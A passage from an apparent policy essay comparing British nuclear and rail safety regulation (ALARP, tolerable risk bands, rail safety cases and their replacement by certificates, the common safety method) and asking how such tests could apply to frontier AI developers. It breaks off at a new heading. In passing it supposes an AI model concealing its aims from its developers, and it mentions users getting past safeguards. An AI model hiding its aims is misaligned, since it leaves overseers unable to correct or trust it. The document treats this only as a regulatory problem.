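No plant is perfectly safe, so at every hold point ONR has to judge whether a company has made its plant safe enough. Under British law, that judgement involves comparing risk with cost. The general duties in the 1974 Act apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Engineers and inspectors more often speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* treats the two terms as interchangeable for practical purposes.

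To reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A platform operator cannot refuse a better compressor seal merely because it costs slightly more than the harm it is likely to prevent, but the operator need not rebuild the whole platform to remove a tiny chance of a minor leak.

### Where the test comes from

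The Court of Appeal set out the test for what is reasonably practicable in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway had given way and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The law required mine owners to make such roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and must do so before any accident happened. The owner could escape liability only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board had not shown this, and it lost.

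Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts a similar burden of proof on the accused in criminal cases. Once prosecutors have shown that a company exposed people to a risk, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 2002 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that this violated the presumption of innocence, partly because a company usually knows better than prosecutors what it could have done. If nobody can estimate an AI model's risk with confidence, a developer prosecuted under section 40 would probably lose, because it would have the burden of proof.

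The European Commission thought the British wording too generous to employers. It argued that a 1989 directive made employers responsible for all harm to workers' health and safety, except harm caused by exceptional or unforeseeable events, and did not allow them to weigh cost. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause failed to meet the directive. Britain could therefore keep its test, but the court did not endorse any particular ratio of cost to risk.

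British judges have not settled the ratio either. Fingleton found that some had asked whether a precaution was disproportionate to the risk, and others whether it was grossly disproportionate. In the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts.

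### Three bands of risk

A very dangerous activity can pass a test that only compares costs with risks, because there may be no affordable safeguards left to add. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its figures refer to one person's chance of dying from the activity in a year.

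| Band | Workers | The public | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Normally refuses the activity, whatever its benefits |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Allows it if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Does not usually press for more, though the legal duty still applies |

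Separate criteria cover single accidents that kill many people. HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. ONR sets a stricter upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more.

These upper levels are less strict than the word "unacceptable" suggests. Some of ONR's are legal limits, such as the annual limits on radiation doses to workers and the public. ONR expects new plants to meet the others too, but according to Fingleton, it may let an existing plant operate above them if the owner has no reasonably practicable remedy in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk.

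The limits for individuals would transfer badly to AI because they suit hazards that expose few people. A risk of 1 in a million a year to each of 2,000 people living near a chemical works means one expected death every 500 years. The same risk to each of Britain's roughly 69 million residents means 69 expected deaths a year, yet it is still at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. An AI regulator would need limits for harm to whole societies, and the 50-death criterion is too crude for that. Taken literally, it sets the same maximum frequency for an event that kills 50 million people as for one that kills 50.

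Limiting each company's risk can also fail to control the total risk. Fingleton found that nobody had a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable across the whole nuclear sector, so one organisation's delay in improving a dockyard could affect the safety of another's operations at sea. If ten AI developers each kept the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

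### The sum for an AI safeguard

For risks in the tolerable band, a company has to weigh each possible measure. It must take the measure unless:

cost per year > disproportion factor × deaths averted per year × value of preventing a death

The number of deaths averted is the number of people the accident would kill, multiplied by the reduction in the accident's yearly probability. The disproportion factor sets how far the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefit before the company can refuse it. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 at the upper risk level and 1 at the broadly acceptable level. The value of preventing a death is the amount a government considers worth spending to avoid one death among a large population. Fingleton's comparison with the cost of a tunnel to protect bats from a new railway implies a Treasury figure of about £1.8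 million.

Suppose a safeguard would eliminate the chance of an AI model helping someone cause an event that kills 1,000 people. The table is based on assumptions of £2 million per death and a factor of 10.

| Yearly chance of the event without the safeguard | Expected deaths averted per year | Most the developer must spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | £200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | £2 million |
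| 1 in a million | 0.001 | £20,000 |

The answer therefore depends mainly on the probability, which is uncertain. Engineers can use the records of thousands of similar valves to estimate how often one fails, but an AI developer has to guess how many people want to cause such an event, how much the model would help them, and what else would stop them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, called estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". If two competent experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, one may advise the developer to spend £2 million a year and the other £200 million.

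The probability also determines whether the developer should do this calculation. A chance of 1 in 100 is fifty times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, so a regulator applying that limit would normally refuse the release until the developer had reduced the risk. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is within HSE's limit but ten times ONR's limit for nuclear accidents. If the developer treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and used a factor of 1, it would have to spend only £2,000 a year.

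The legal test counts time as well as money, so a developer could include the cost of delay. If waiting three months for a safeguard cost it £500 million in lost revenue, the developer would not have to wait, even in the table's worst case. Only the upper limit on risk could then prevent release.

### Good practice in place of sums

Even nuclear companies, which estimate the probability of accidents in detail, seldom calculate the cost of preventing them in the same way. Fingleton found that a large majority of their ALARP arguments were qualitative. HSE and ONR usually start from relevant good practice, meaning established standards and methods for controlling a hazard. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis in support of a safety case but not as the whole argument.

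Relying on good practice saves companies and inspectors from repeating a comparison that others have already made. Good practice is also harder to manipulate than a calculation. A company that dislikes a safeguard can make it look unreasonable by dividing its estimate of the accident's probability by ten, and an inspector may struggle to prove the new estimate wrong.

Fingleton argues that the nuclear industry now treats good practice as compulsory rules that get stricter with each new plant, even when the risk has not grown. During ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors cited a 30 cm lift limit from Sizewell B, although the two designs differ fundamentally. One alternative they discussed required a 230-metre ramp structure. The designer eventually won acceptance for its original layout, after considerable delay and expense. Companies can also resist such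 demands earlier, as the Atomic Weapons Establishment did when it saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility.

A numerical target can harden in the same way. ONR derived a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts from the risk of death that HSE considers broadly acceptable, 1 in a million a year. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of fatal cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionately less, so 0.02 millisieverts adds a risk of 1 in a million. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR uses the 0.02 figure to decide when further scrutiny is a poor use of its time, but according to Fingleton, both companies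 and inspectors treat it as something to achieve. Regulators lowered some dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

Frontier AI has few practices that years of use have shown to work. If good practice means whatever the leading developers do, a regulator has no basis for demanding a safeguard that all of them omit. Developers racing to release models have little reason to adopt a costly safeguard first, so practice might not tighten by itself as it did in nuclear power.

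A danger of writing an AI code of practice early is that it could protect developers from liability for harms that its writers did not yet understand. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, for example, knitting workers had suffered hearing damage at noise levels below the 90 decibels in the official code of the time. A majority of the Supreme Court held that ordinary employers could rely on that code until the late 1980s.

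Developers can borrow some practices from other industries, much as Fingleton wants nuclear companies to learn from aviation, oil and gas, and pharmaceuticals. Other industries know a good deal about protecting valuable files, limiting staff access and investigating near misses. They know much less about detecting whether a model is concealing its aims. For that problem, a regulator would have to fall back on comparing cost and risk, even though nobody knows the probabilities involved.

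### When the possible harm has no limit

Feakins and colleagues write that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Ordinary industries do not face this problem. They argue that the ALARP principle "ameliorates" it. Under this principle, a developer could stop adding safeguards once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and might then release the model despite the remaining risk.

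Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss. No finite cost can be disproportionate to removing that risk, so the developer never reaches the point at which it may stop reducing it.

Putting a finite value on human extinction still does not let a developer work out how much to spend on a safeguard. At £2 million each, eight billion deaths come to £16 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would justify spending £160 billion a year, while one that cut it by one in a billion would justify £160 million. No available test can show which of these reductions a safeguard achieves. The £2 million figure is also a poor guide here, because officials derive such figures from what people will pay for small reductions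 in everyday risks, and it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

ALARP is more useful for choosing among safeguards than for deciding whether to release a model. A developer can often tell that one filter blocks more dangerous requests than another at the same cost, without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. If a measure is cheap and clearly helps, the developer should adopt it on almost any estimate of that likelihood. But the model may still be too dangerous to release after the developer has adopted every measure it can afford.

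Feakins and colleagues also omit the upper limit from their account of when a developer might proceed. Under HSE's scheme, a company with an unacceptable risk normally cannot justify proceeding on the grounds that further improvements would cost too much. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, someone would have to set that limit separately and decide who must show that a model's risk falls below it.

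### Proposals to apply such tests to AI

Koessler and colleagues focus mainly on such limits. They list ALARP as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable, along with using the best available technology and getting the consent of the people affected. They themselves propose risk thresholds, which set how likely a given harm is allowed to be. For example, a threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a certain amount of economic damage.

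Because risk estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A developer would work out which abilities could push the risk over the limit, then test its models for them. They want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not settle them, and warn that a numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

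They leave open how much the cost of safeguards should count, which is the question ALARP addresses, but they say regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. For nuclear power, Fingleton wants the elected government to set them instead, because deciding what is tolerable means weighing an activity's risks against its benefits to society. ALARP itself largely leaves out those wider benefits. Under this arrangement, a government could consider what AI might do for medicine when it set the limits, but a developer could not cite future cures as a reason to skip a safeguard.

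*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues more directly for considering cost. The European Commission's draft of the Act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper argues that this was unworkable and favours the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits.

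The evidence comes from medical devices, where European law also required risk to be reduced "as far as possible". An international standard had treated this phrase as similar to ALARP. In 2010, three years after losing its case against Britain, the Commission objected, and a revised version of the standard left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they did not know where manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers came to meet the requirement by showing that their measures were state of the art, which brought them back to something like good practice.

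This is good evidence that banning talk of cost leads people to weigh it without saying so. It is weaker evidence that openly weighing cost against risk would work for frontier AI, because the makers of a medical device usually know much more about how it can injure a patient than AI developers know about how their systems can cause harm. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and that clause still does not mention cost.

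### The plan to relax the test

Fingleton's 2025 review proposed three changes to how the nuclear industry applies ALARP, as part of its wider complaint about excessive caution:

- The government would define tolerable risk for nuclear power. It would direct ONR to presume that a broadly acceptable risk is already ALARP, unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise.
- Regulators would review their numerical targets, and leave it to companies to identify good practice.
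- New regulations would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate.

Under the new test, a company would consider the type of hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could cause, the cost and difficulty of a measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* describes this test as the same in substance as one the law firm had submitted to the review.

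The UK government supported the proposals but softened them. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation but did not commit to abolishing the term. It also promised to consult on the change and keep the existing level of protection for workers and the public. An expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should interpret the three bands, and consider whether broadly acceptable risks should count as ALARP. HSE's framework, the legal dose limits and the standard model of radiation risk would not change.

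The government also intends to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. An AI regulator with a similar remit could expect developers to argue that a costly safeguard would help a rival country.

Progress since then has been uneven. ONR's consultation on its safety assessment principles ran until 18 September, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). ONR has also published a policy explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept, not something the law prescribes. But *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the government's clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late. ONR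 therefore seems to have consulted on its principles before the government had settled definitions they were supposed to reflect.

The case for relaxing the test is stronger in nuclear power than it would be in AI. If ONR's dose targets are already cautious, a disproportion factor of 10 may count the same caution twice. Nobody knows whether estimates of AI risk are too high or too low, so the factor would be one of the few allowances for error in the calculation. Without it, the developer facing a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths could refuse any safeguard that cost more than £200,000 a year, a tenth of the earlier figure. Under Fingleton's test, it could also object that a safeguard might prevent a desirable activity, in this case releasing the model.

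## Britain's rail safety cases and why they were replaced

Britain's railways had safety cases from 1994 to 2006. Of the four industries, rail is the only one in which Britain adopted safety cases and then gave them up. Until the end of 2000, the company that ran the track judged the safety cases of the companies that ran trains on it. After that, HSE judged all the safety cases.

### Clapham Junction and privatisation

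On 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in south London, and 35 people died. The driver had obeyed the signals. A technician renewing the signalling had left an old wire loose and still connected at one end. The wire later touched its former terminal and fed current to a signal, which showed the line as clear while a train stood on it. The inquiry, led by the barrister Anthony Hidden, found that the technician had taken one day off in 13 weeks and that nobody had made the independent wire count that would have exposed the mistake.

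British Rail, the state company that ran both the track and the trains, had procedures for this work, but its staff did not follow them. A safety case that only described the procedures would have had the same weakness.

Privatisation added the problem of coordinating safety between companies. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail into about 100 organisations, according to *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007). In *The economics of railway safety* (2013), Andrew Evans, who studies transport risk at Imperial College London, listed the dangers of such a change: responsibilities could fall between companies, warnings might not reach the people who needed them, and newcomers might lack experience. British Rail could settle a question about signals and drivers with an internal instruction, but separate companies needed another way to coordinate their arrangements.

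### The track company as judge

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, about five weeks before privatisation. Under them, Railtrack, the new company in charge of track and signals, needed HSE to accept its safety case before it could let anyone run trains. Railtrack then decided whether to accept each train operator's case.

HSE and Railtrack applied different tests. HSE had to be "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Railtrack had to be satisfied that the operator's procedures, together with everyone else's, could ensure that Railtrack met its own safety duties. Those duties were broad because they included those under section 3 of the 1974 Act, but the regulations did not require Railtrack to decide whether the operator had made a good case overall.

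There were sensible reasons to give Railtrack this role. A driver's safety depends on signals the train company does not control, and Railtrack was best placed to see how dozens of operators' procedures fitted together. Each operator had to agree in writing to follow Railtrack's reasonable requests on matters affecting Railtrack's duties. Railtrack had to explain in its own safety case how it would scrutinise the operators' cases and make sure operators followed them.

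Railtrack also had to keep a record of its scrutiny and send HSE a copy of every case it accepted. An operator could appeal to the Secretary of State if Railtrack refused its case or delayed unreasonably. This protected train companies from a track owner that wanted to keep them off the network. The same regulation gave no right of appeal to anyone who thought Railtrack had been too lenient, although HSE could still use its ordinary enforcement powers. Leniency was arguably the greater danger, because Railtrack earned much of its income from the operators whose cases it judged.

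As in the offshore regime, a company committed an offence if it departed from its accepted case, but it had a defence if following the procedures would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case. Each company also had to review its case thoroughly at least every three years.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western Trains express passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven passengers. According to the trade journal Railway Gazette, the driver had been packing a bag on the cab floor. The train carried two devices that might have prevented the collision, but neither was switched on. One was the standard warning system, which alerts drivers to signals ahead. The other was automatic train protection (ATP), which applies the brakes if a train is going too fast for the track or signals.

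A court fined Great Western £1.5 million under the 1974 Act. The company's safety case had passed Railtrack's scrutiny, but the company had no effective system to stop an express from running without a working warning device.

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter train leaving Paddington passed signal SN109 at red and collided with a Great Western express at Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people. Evans, in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, called it by far the most severe accident in Great Britain involving modern rolling stock.

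Drivers had already passed SN109 at danger eight times since August 1993. Bridges and overhead electrical equipment obstructed their view of the signal, its lamps had an unusual layout, and on the morning of the accident the sun was low and bright. Lord Cullen, who led this inquiry as well as the one into Piper Alpha, concluded that the driver had probably believed the signal allowed the train to proceed. The driver had qualified less than two weeks before the accident, and the training had not covered SN109's history. Railtrack had failed to convene the committee that should have examined how well drivers could see the signal, and had not acted properly on the recommendations of earlier investigations.

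Driver training came under Thames Trains' safety case, which Railtrack had accepted. The signal was part of the infrastructure, so it came under Railtrack's own case, which HSE had accepted. Ladbroke Grove therefore does not show that a regulator would have been a better judge of safety cases than Railtrack. Cullen also criticised HSE's railway inspectorate, which he thought had too few resources, pursued problems without enough vigour and trusted the companies too much.

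Wilkinson defends safety cases by arguing that accidents usually happen because operators fail to meet the standards in their own cases. This fits Ladbroke Grove but is only a partial defence, because a good safety case should also show how managers will find out that staff have stopped following a procedure, and what they will do about it. Railtrack had recorded eight incidents at one signal before the crash. Anyone who compared those records with its safety case would have had good reason to doubt that its procedures worked.

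### Moving the decision to HSE

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* came into force on 31 December 2000. Railtrack still needed HSE to accept its safety case before letting anyone use its track. HSE also took over from Railtrack the final decision on the safety cases of train operators, who were Railtrack's customers.

The new regulations had already taken effect when Cullen published his inquiry's two reports in June and September 2001, so the reports did not prompt the change. The inquiry heard strong criticism of safety cases written by outside consultants, but Wilkinson notes that it endorsed the concept.

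Cullen also recommended an independent body to investigate rail accidents, which became the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Independent investigation matters more once a regulator accepts safety cases. Wilkinson warns that after an accident, the public may see the regulator as part of the problem. If the regulator investigated alone, it would have to judge whether it had been wrong to accept the safety case.

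### From safety cases to certificates

HSE judged every railway safety case for only about five years. In 2006 the government replaced the regime with the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations (ROGS). According to an official memorandum published by the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), the main reason was to implement the European Union's Railway Safety Directive. The government also used the change to consolidate British rules. Responsibility for rail safety passed from HSE to ORR on 1 April 2006.

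Under ROGS a main-line train operator needs a safety certificate, and the company managing the track needs a safety authorisation. ORR grants both after assessing the company's safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk, including training, audits and accident investigation. Companies also have to assess their risks, and for significant technical changes they use the European risk acceptance principles. Companies therefore still need ORR's permission to operate, but they no longer have to submit a safety case.

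The change was smaller than the new names suggest. The 1994 regulations already focused on "procedures and arrangements", and a company had to follow those it had described. Much of a railway safety case described a management system. With the certificate, that system became the main thing ORR assessed.

British officials had their own reasons for replacing safety cases. According to the Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the ROGS*, they wanted quicker, less bureaucratic certification, and they wanted inspectors to spend more effort checking on site that operators were controlling their risks. ROGS also removed the need for formal approval before non-main-line railways introduced new or altered equipment.

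The original assessment estimated that the change would cost businesses between £5 million and £9.4 million a year, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Railways and other guided transport systems* (2016). Officials expected companies to save time later because they could fit their systems to their own size and complexity.

None of these reasons was a finding that safety cases had failed to prevent accidents. But the government thought it could keep the railway safe without them, and it has not brought them back since the UK left the EU. ORR's *Impact of ROGS* records three reviews of the regulations, the latest in 2025.

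Papers on AI safety cases still cite the 2000 regulations as current practice, as Buhl and colleagues did 18 years after ROGS replaced them. The error hides a choice that AI regulators would face. They could approve safety cases, as Britain's rail regulators did before 2006, or they could approve a developer's safety framework and then inspect whether the company follows it, which is closer to how rail is regulated now. Approving a framework would take less work than reviewing a case for every model, but it would be risky if a new model had abilities that the developer had not foreseen when writing the framework. A train company's new trains usually have much more in common with its old ones than new AI models have with earlier models.

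### Train protection and the limits of ALARP

The most important new safety equipment of the period came from a fixed rule. British Rail had planned to install automatic train protection (ATP) across the network. Hidden recommended it after the Clapham crash, although it could not have prevented that crash because the signal itself was wrong. Two pilot projects showed that ATP worked but was expensive. HSE advised that fitting it everywhere was not reasonably practicable by its usual criteria, and in March 1995 the transport minister decided against doing so.

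The railway instead developed a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It brakes trains that approach certain signals too fast or pass them at red, but it does not supervise trains continuously. Evans compared the two systems over 20 years.

| System | Cost | Value of safety benefits | Cost divided by benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, as assessed in 1994 | £482 million | £57 million | 8.5 |
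| TPWS, as assessed in 2002 | £550 million | £99 million | 5.6 |

Both systems cost far more than their benefits were worth, so a company could argue that neither was reasonably practicable, and a regulator using a disproportion factor of 1 would have agreed. But both cost-to-benefit ratios are below the factor of 10 that the nuclear industry uses near its upper risk limit, so a regulator using that factor would have required both systems.

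For TPWS, ministers avoided the argument by making the system compulsory. They published the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 that August, eight weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash, and set a deadline of 1 January 2004. According to Railway Gazette, Railtrack had said that fitting only 25% of signals would provide more than 96% of the safety benefits. The railway completed installation in 2002 and 2003.

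Working Automatic Train Protection (ATP) could have prevented both the Southall and Ladbroke Grove accidents. By the end of 2019, there had been no fatal accident of that kind since the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was installed. Safety cases had left each company to argue about whether the equipment was worth the cost, whereas the rule required it across the whole network. This is a good reason for an AI regulator to keep the power to require a specific safeguard, even if developers normally choose their own.

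### Fatal accidents before and after 1994

Evans tested whether privatisation had made the railway more dangerous. He fitted a trend to the accident record from 1967 to 1993, when fatal train accidents per train-kilometre were falling by about 5% a year. The trend predicted 10.8 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1994 and 2003, and 9 occurred. More people died in them than expected, but only because Ladbroke Grove was so severe.

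Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made safety worse, but did not claim that it had improved safety. The comparison is even weaker evidence about safety cases, because they were introduced within weeks of privatisation and any effects of the two cannot be separated. The accident counts are also very small, and the difference of 1.8 accidents has a standard error of 5.0. If safety cases had prevented a third of fatal train accidents, the expected number would have been about 7, and a count of 9 is consistent with both that effect and none.

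Accidents to individuals, such as workers or passengers struck by trains, give a clearer result because they are more common. The earlier trend predicted 319 fatal accidents of this kind between 1994 and 2003, but there were 209. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Safety cases may have contributed, but so may other changes after 1993, and Evans's method cannot separate their effects.

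*Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways* (Evans, 2020) contains a longer record. The table shows fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, but excludes collisions with road vehicles.

| Period | Preventable by ATP | Other | Accidents per billion train-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1971 | 9 | 16 | 11.1 |
| 1972–1976 | 7 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 1977–1981 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1982–1986 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
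| 1987–1991 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1992–1996 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2002–2006 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–2011 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accident rate more than halved before safety cases became compulsory on the railway in 1994. It fell faster afterwards, and TPWS cannot explain all of this, because accidents that ATP could not have prevented also became rarer. Supporters of safety cases could cite this faster fall, but accidents did not return when ROGS replaced safety cases, and there were no fatal accidents of this type from 2008 to 2019.

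That run does not prove certificates work better. Even if the underlying rate had stayed at one accident every five years, there would have been about a one in eleven chance of twelve years without any. The run ended with a derailment at Carmont in 2020, and a passenger died in a collision at Talerddig in 2024, according to the *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. In its *Annual Report for 2025*, RAIB still described the railway as "statistically ever-safer", although it had investigated a relatively high number of fatal accidents that year.

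Comparisons with other countries also suggest that safety cases were not the main reason accidents fell. Fatal train accidents per kilometre fell by 5.5% a year in Britain from 1967 to 2003 and by 6.3% a year across the EU from 1990 to 2009. In Japan, which had no British-style safety cases, all train accidents fell by 6.5% a year from 1971 to 2006. Evans's later work on Europe, summarised by the transport safety charity PACTS, found that the mix of causes had stayed much the same, so the improvement did not come from reducing just one type of accident. Better equipment, training and maintenance could all have reduced accidents in countries with very different laws.

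Rail statistics therefore don't support a claim that safety cases reduced fatal train accidents, and they can't rule out a moderate benefit either.

### Who should judge an AI safety case

An AI developer that sells access to its model would be in much the same position as Railtrack if the law let it approve its customers' safety cases. It would know more about the model than anyone else, but it would lose income whenever it refused a customer. Google DeepMind's arrangement is less independent than Railtrack's, because a body inside the company approves the company's own safety cases, while Railtrack judged other firms' safety cases.

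The 1994 regulations contained a better arrangement, but only for some stations, such as those served by track that more than one company controlled. HSE decided whether to accept the station operator's case, but first had to consider the track companies' views on matters affecting their own safety duties. For a model running on another company's servers, the developer could assess the host's safety case and report any weaknesses to a regulator, which would make the decision. The regulator would benefit from the developer's knowledge without letting it approve its own customers.

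Changing who assessed safety cases would not have fixed signal SN109, because HSE had already accepted the safety case that covered it. An AI regulator would need the developer's safety case and its incident records, including each time a user got past a safeguard or staff ignored a monitoring alert. It would also need enough inspectors to follow up repeated failures, and the power to restrict the model's use until the developer had dealt with them.

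## Three ways to accept a risk, from rail to AI

British train companies no longer write safety cases, but before making a significant change to the main-line railway they must still show that the risks of the change are acceptable. They do this with the common safety method, which the EU adopted in 2009 and revised in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Britain kept the revised version after leaving the EU. The method permits three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, called risk acceptance principles. These inspired the three kinds of argument that Buhl and colleagues suggest for AI safety cases.

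### From a proposed change to a declaration

The method covers new equipment, new ways of operating, and reorganisations that could affect operations or maintenance. The organisation that wants to make the change, known as the proposer, has to:

1. Decide whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant.
2. Define the system, including its purpose, boundaries, surroundings and existing safety measures.
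3. Identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and enter it in a hazard record.
4. Choose a risk acceptance principle for each hazard, and use it to work out which safety measures the system needs.
5. Show that the system meets those requirements.
6. Obtain an independent assessor's report, then declare in writing that it has controlled all the identified risks to an acceptable level.

The proposer uses six criteria to decide whether a change is significant: the worst credible result of a failure, how new the change is, how complex it is, whether its effects can be monitored, whether it can be reversed, and what other recent changes have added. The regulation sets no thresholds for them. The regulator's guidance, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), warns companies not to split a significant change into small ones to avoid the process.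 But the assessor cannot question a proposer's decision that a change is not significant. Only the regulator can check how the proposer reached it.

The proposer can set aside hazards whose risk is broadly acceptable. Examples in the guidance are a meteorite strike, which is extremely unlikely, and a paper cut, which does almost no harm. The proposer still records these hazards, and their combined risk must not exceed a defined share of the total risk.

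The assessor can work for the proposer but must have separate line management and must not have helped design the safety measures. The proposer may reject the assessor's conclusions if it explains why in writing. If the change also needs the regulator's authorisation, the regulator must accept the proposer's declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. In a safety case regime, by contrast, the company must persuade the regulator. The rail arrangement saves work where the technology is well understood, but an AI regulator that knew less than the developer would struggle to demonstrate a risk the developer had missed.

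### The three principles and their conditions

| Principle | What the proposer has to show | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Written rules control the hazard | The rail industry widely recognises the rules, or the assessor accepts the case for using them. They are relevant to the hazard, and assessors can obtain them. |
| Reference system | The new system is at least as safe as a similar one | The similar system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment are similar. |
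| Explicit risk estimation | The frequency and severity of harm meet a set criterion | The method reflects the real system, and small changes in the assumptions do not lead to very different safety requirements. |

A proposer can use different principles for different hazards, and the assessor cannot impose one. If a hazard meets the conditions for a code or a reference system, the law treats its risk as acceptable without further analysis. If neither covers the hazard, the proposer must estimate the risk, in numbers or in words. In Britain, the proposer must then reduce that risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

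Years of service without an accident are rarely enough to make something a reference system. The Office of Rail and Road points out that equipment many lives depend on must fail so seldom that its service history alone is unlikely to prove it safe. The new system therefore also has to match the old one's engineering, such as its backup components and the quality checks used to develop it.

For failures of electronic systems, including computers, the regulation sets two numerical targets:

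- **10⁻⁹ per operating hour**, or one failure in a billion hours, if the failure could lead directly to an accident that kills several people
- **10⁻⁷ per operating hour**, or one failure in ten million hours, if it could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one

"Directly" means nothing else has to fail first. Once a proposer meets the target, it does not have to make that failure any rarer. The targets do not apply to purely mechanical equipment or the railway as a whole.

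If 1,000 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year, a function that just met the stricter target would fail about once every 200 years across the fleet. Nobody can confirm such a low rate by running trains for a few years, so engineers have to work it out from the design and component data.

The calculation does not cover mistakes in specification, design, installation or maintenance, which the regulation calls systematic faults. The proposer has to control these separately, through the quality processes in recognised standards. The loose wire that caused the Clapham Junction crash was a systematic fault, and more reliable components would not have prevented it.

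### One signalling change, three principles

The Office of Rail and Road gives an example of a significant change in which a railway replaces signalling based on fixed trackside markers with a system in the driver's cab. Suppose a company does this on a busy line and identifies three hazards.

The new cab equipment could overheat and start a fire. A recognised standard for fire protection on trains covers this kind of equipment, so the company follows the standard and does not need to estimate how often fires will start.

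Drivers could also misread the new display. Another line has used the same display safely for ten years, with similar trains, speeds and training, so the company treats it as a reference system and adopts its safety measures. But drivers on the new line have to switch back to the old signals at a junction. The comparison does not cover mistakes made during the switch, so the company has to deal with them separately.

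Finally, the computer could tell a driver to proceed onto an occupied track. Its software is new and no code or reference system covers it, so the company has to estimate the risk. This failure alone could cause a collision that kills many people, so the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an independent system would stop the train in time, the company can argue for a less demanding target.

### What AI researchers borrowed

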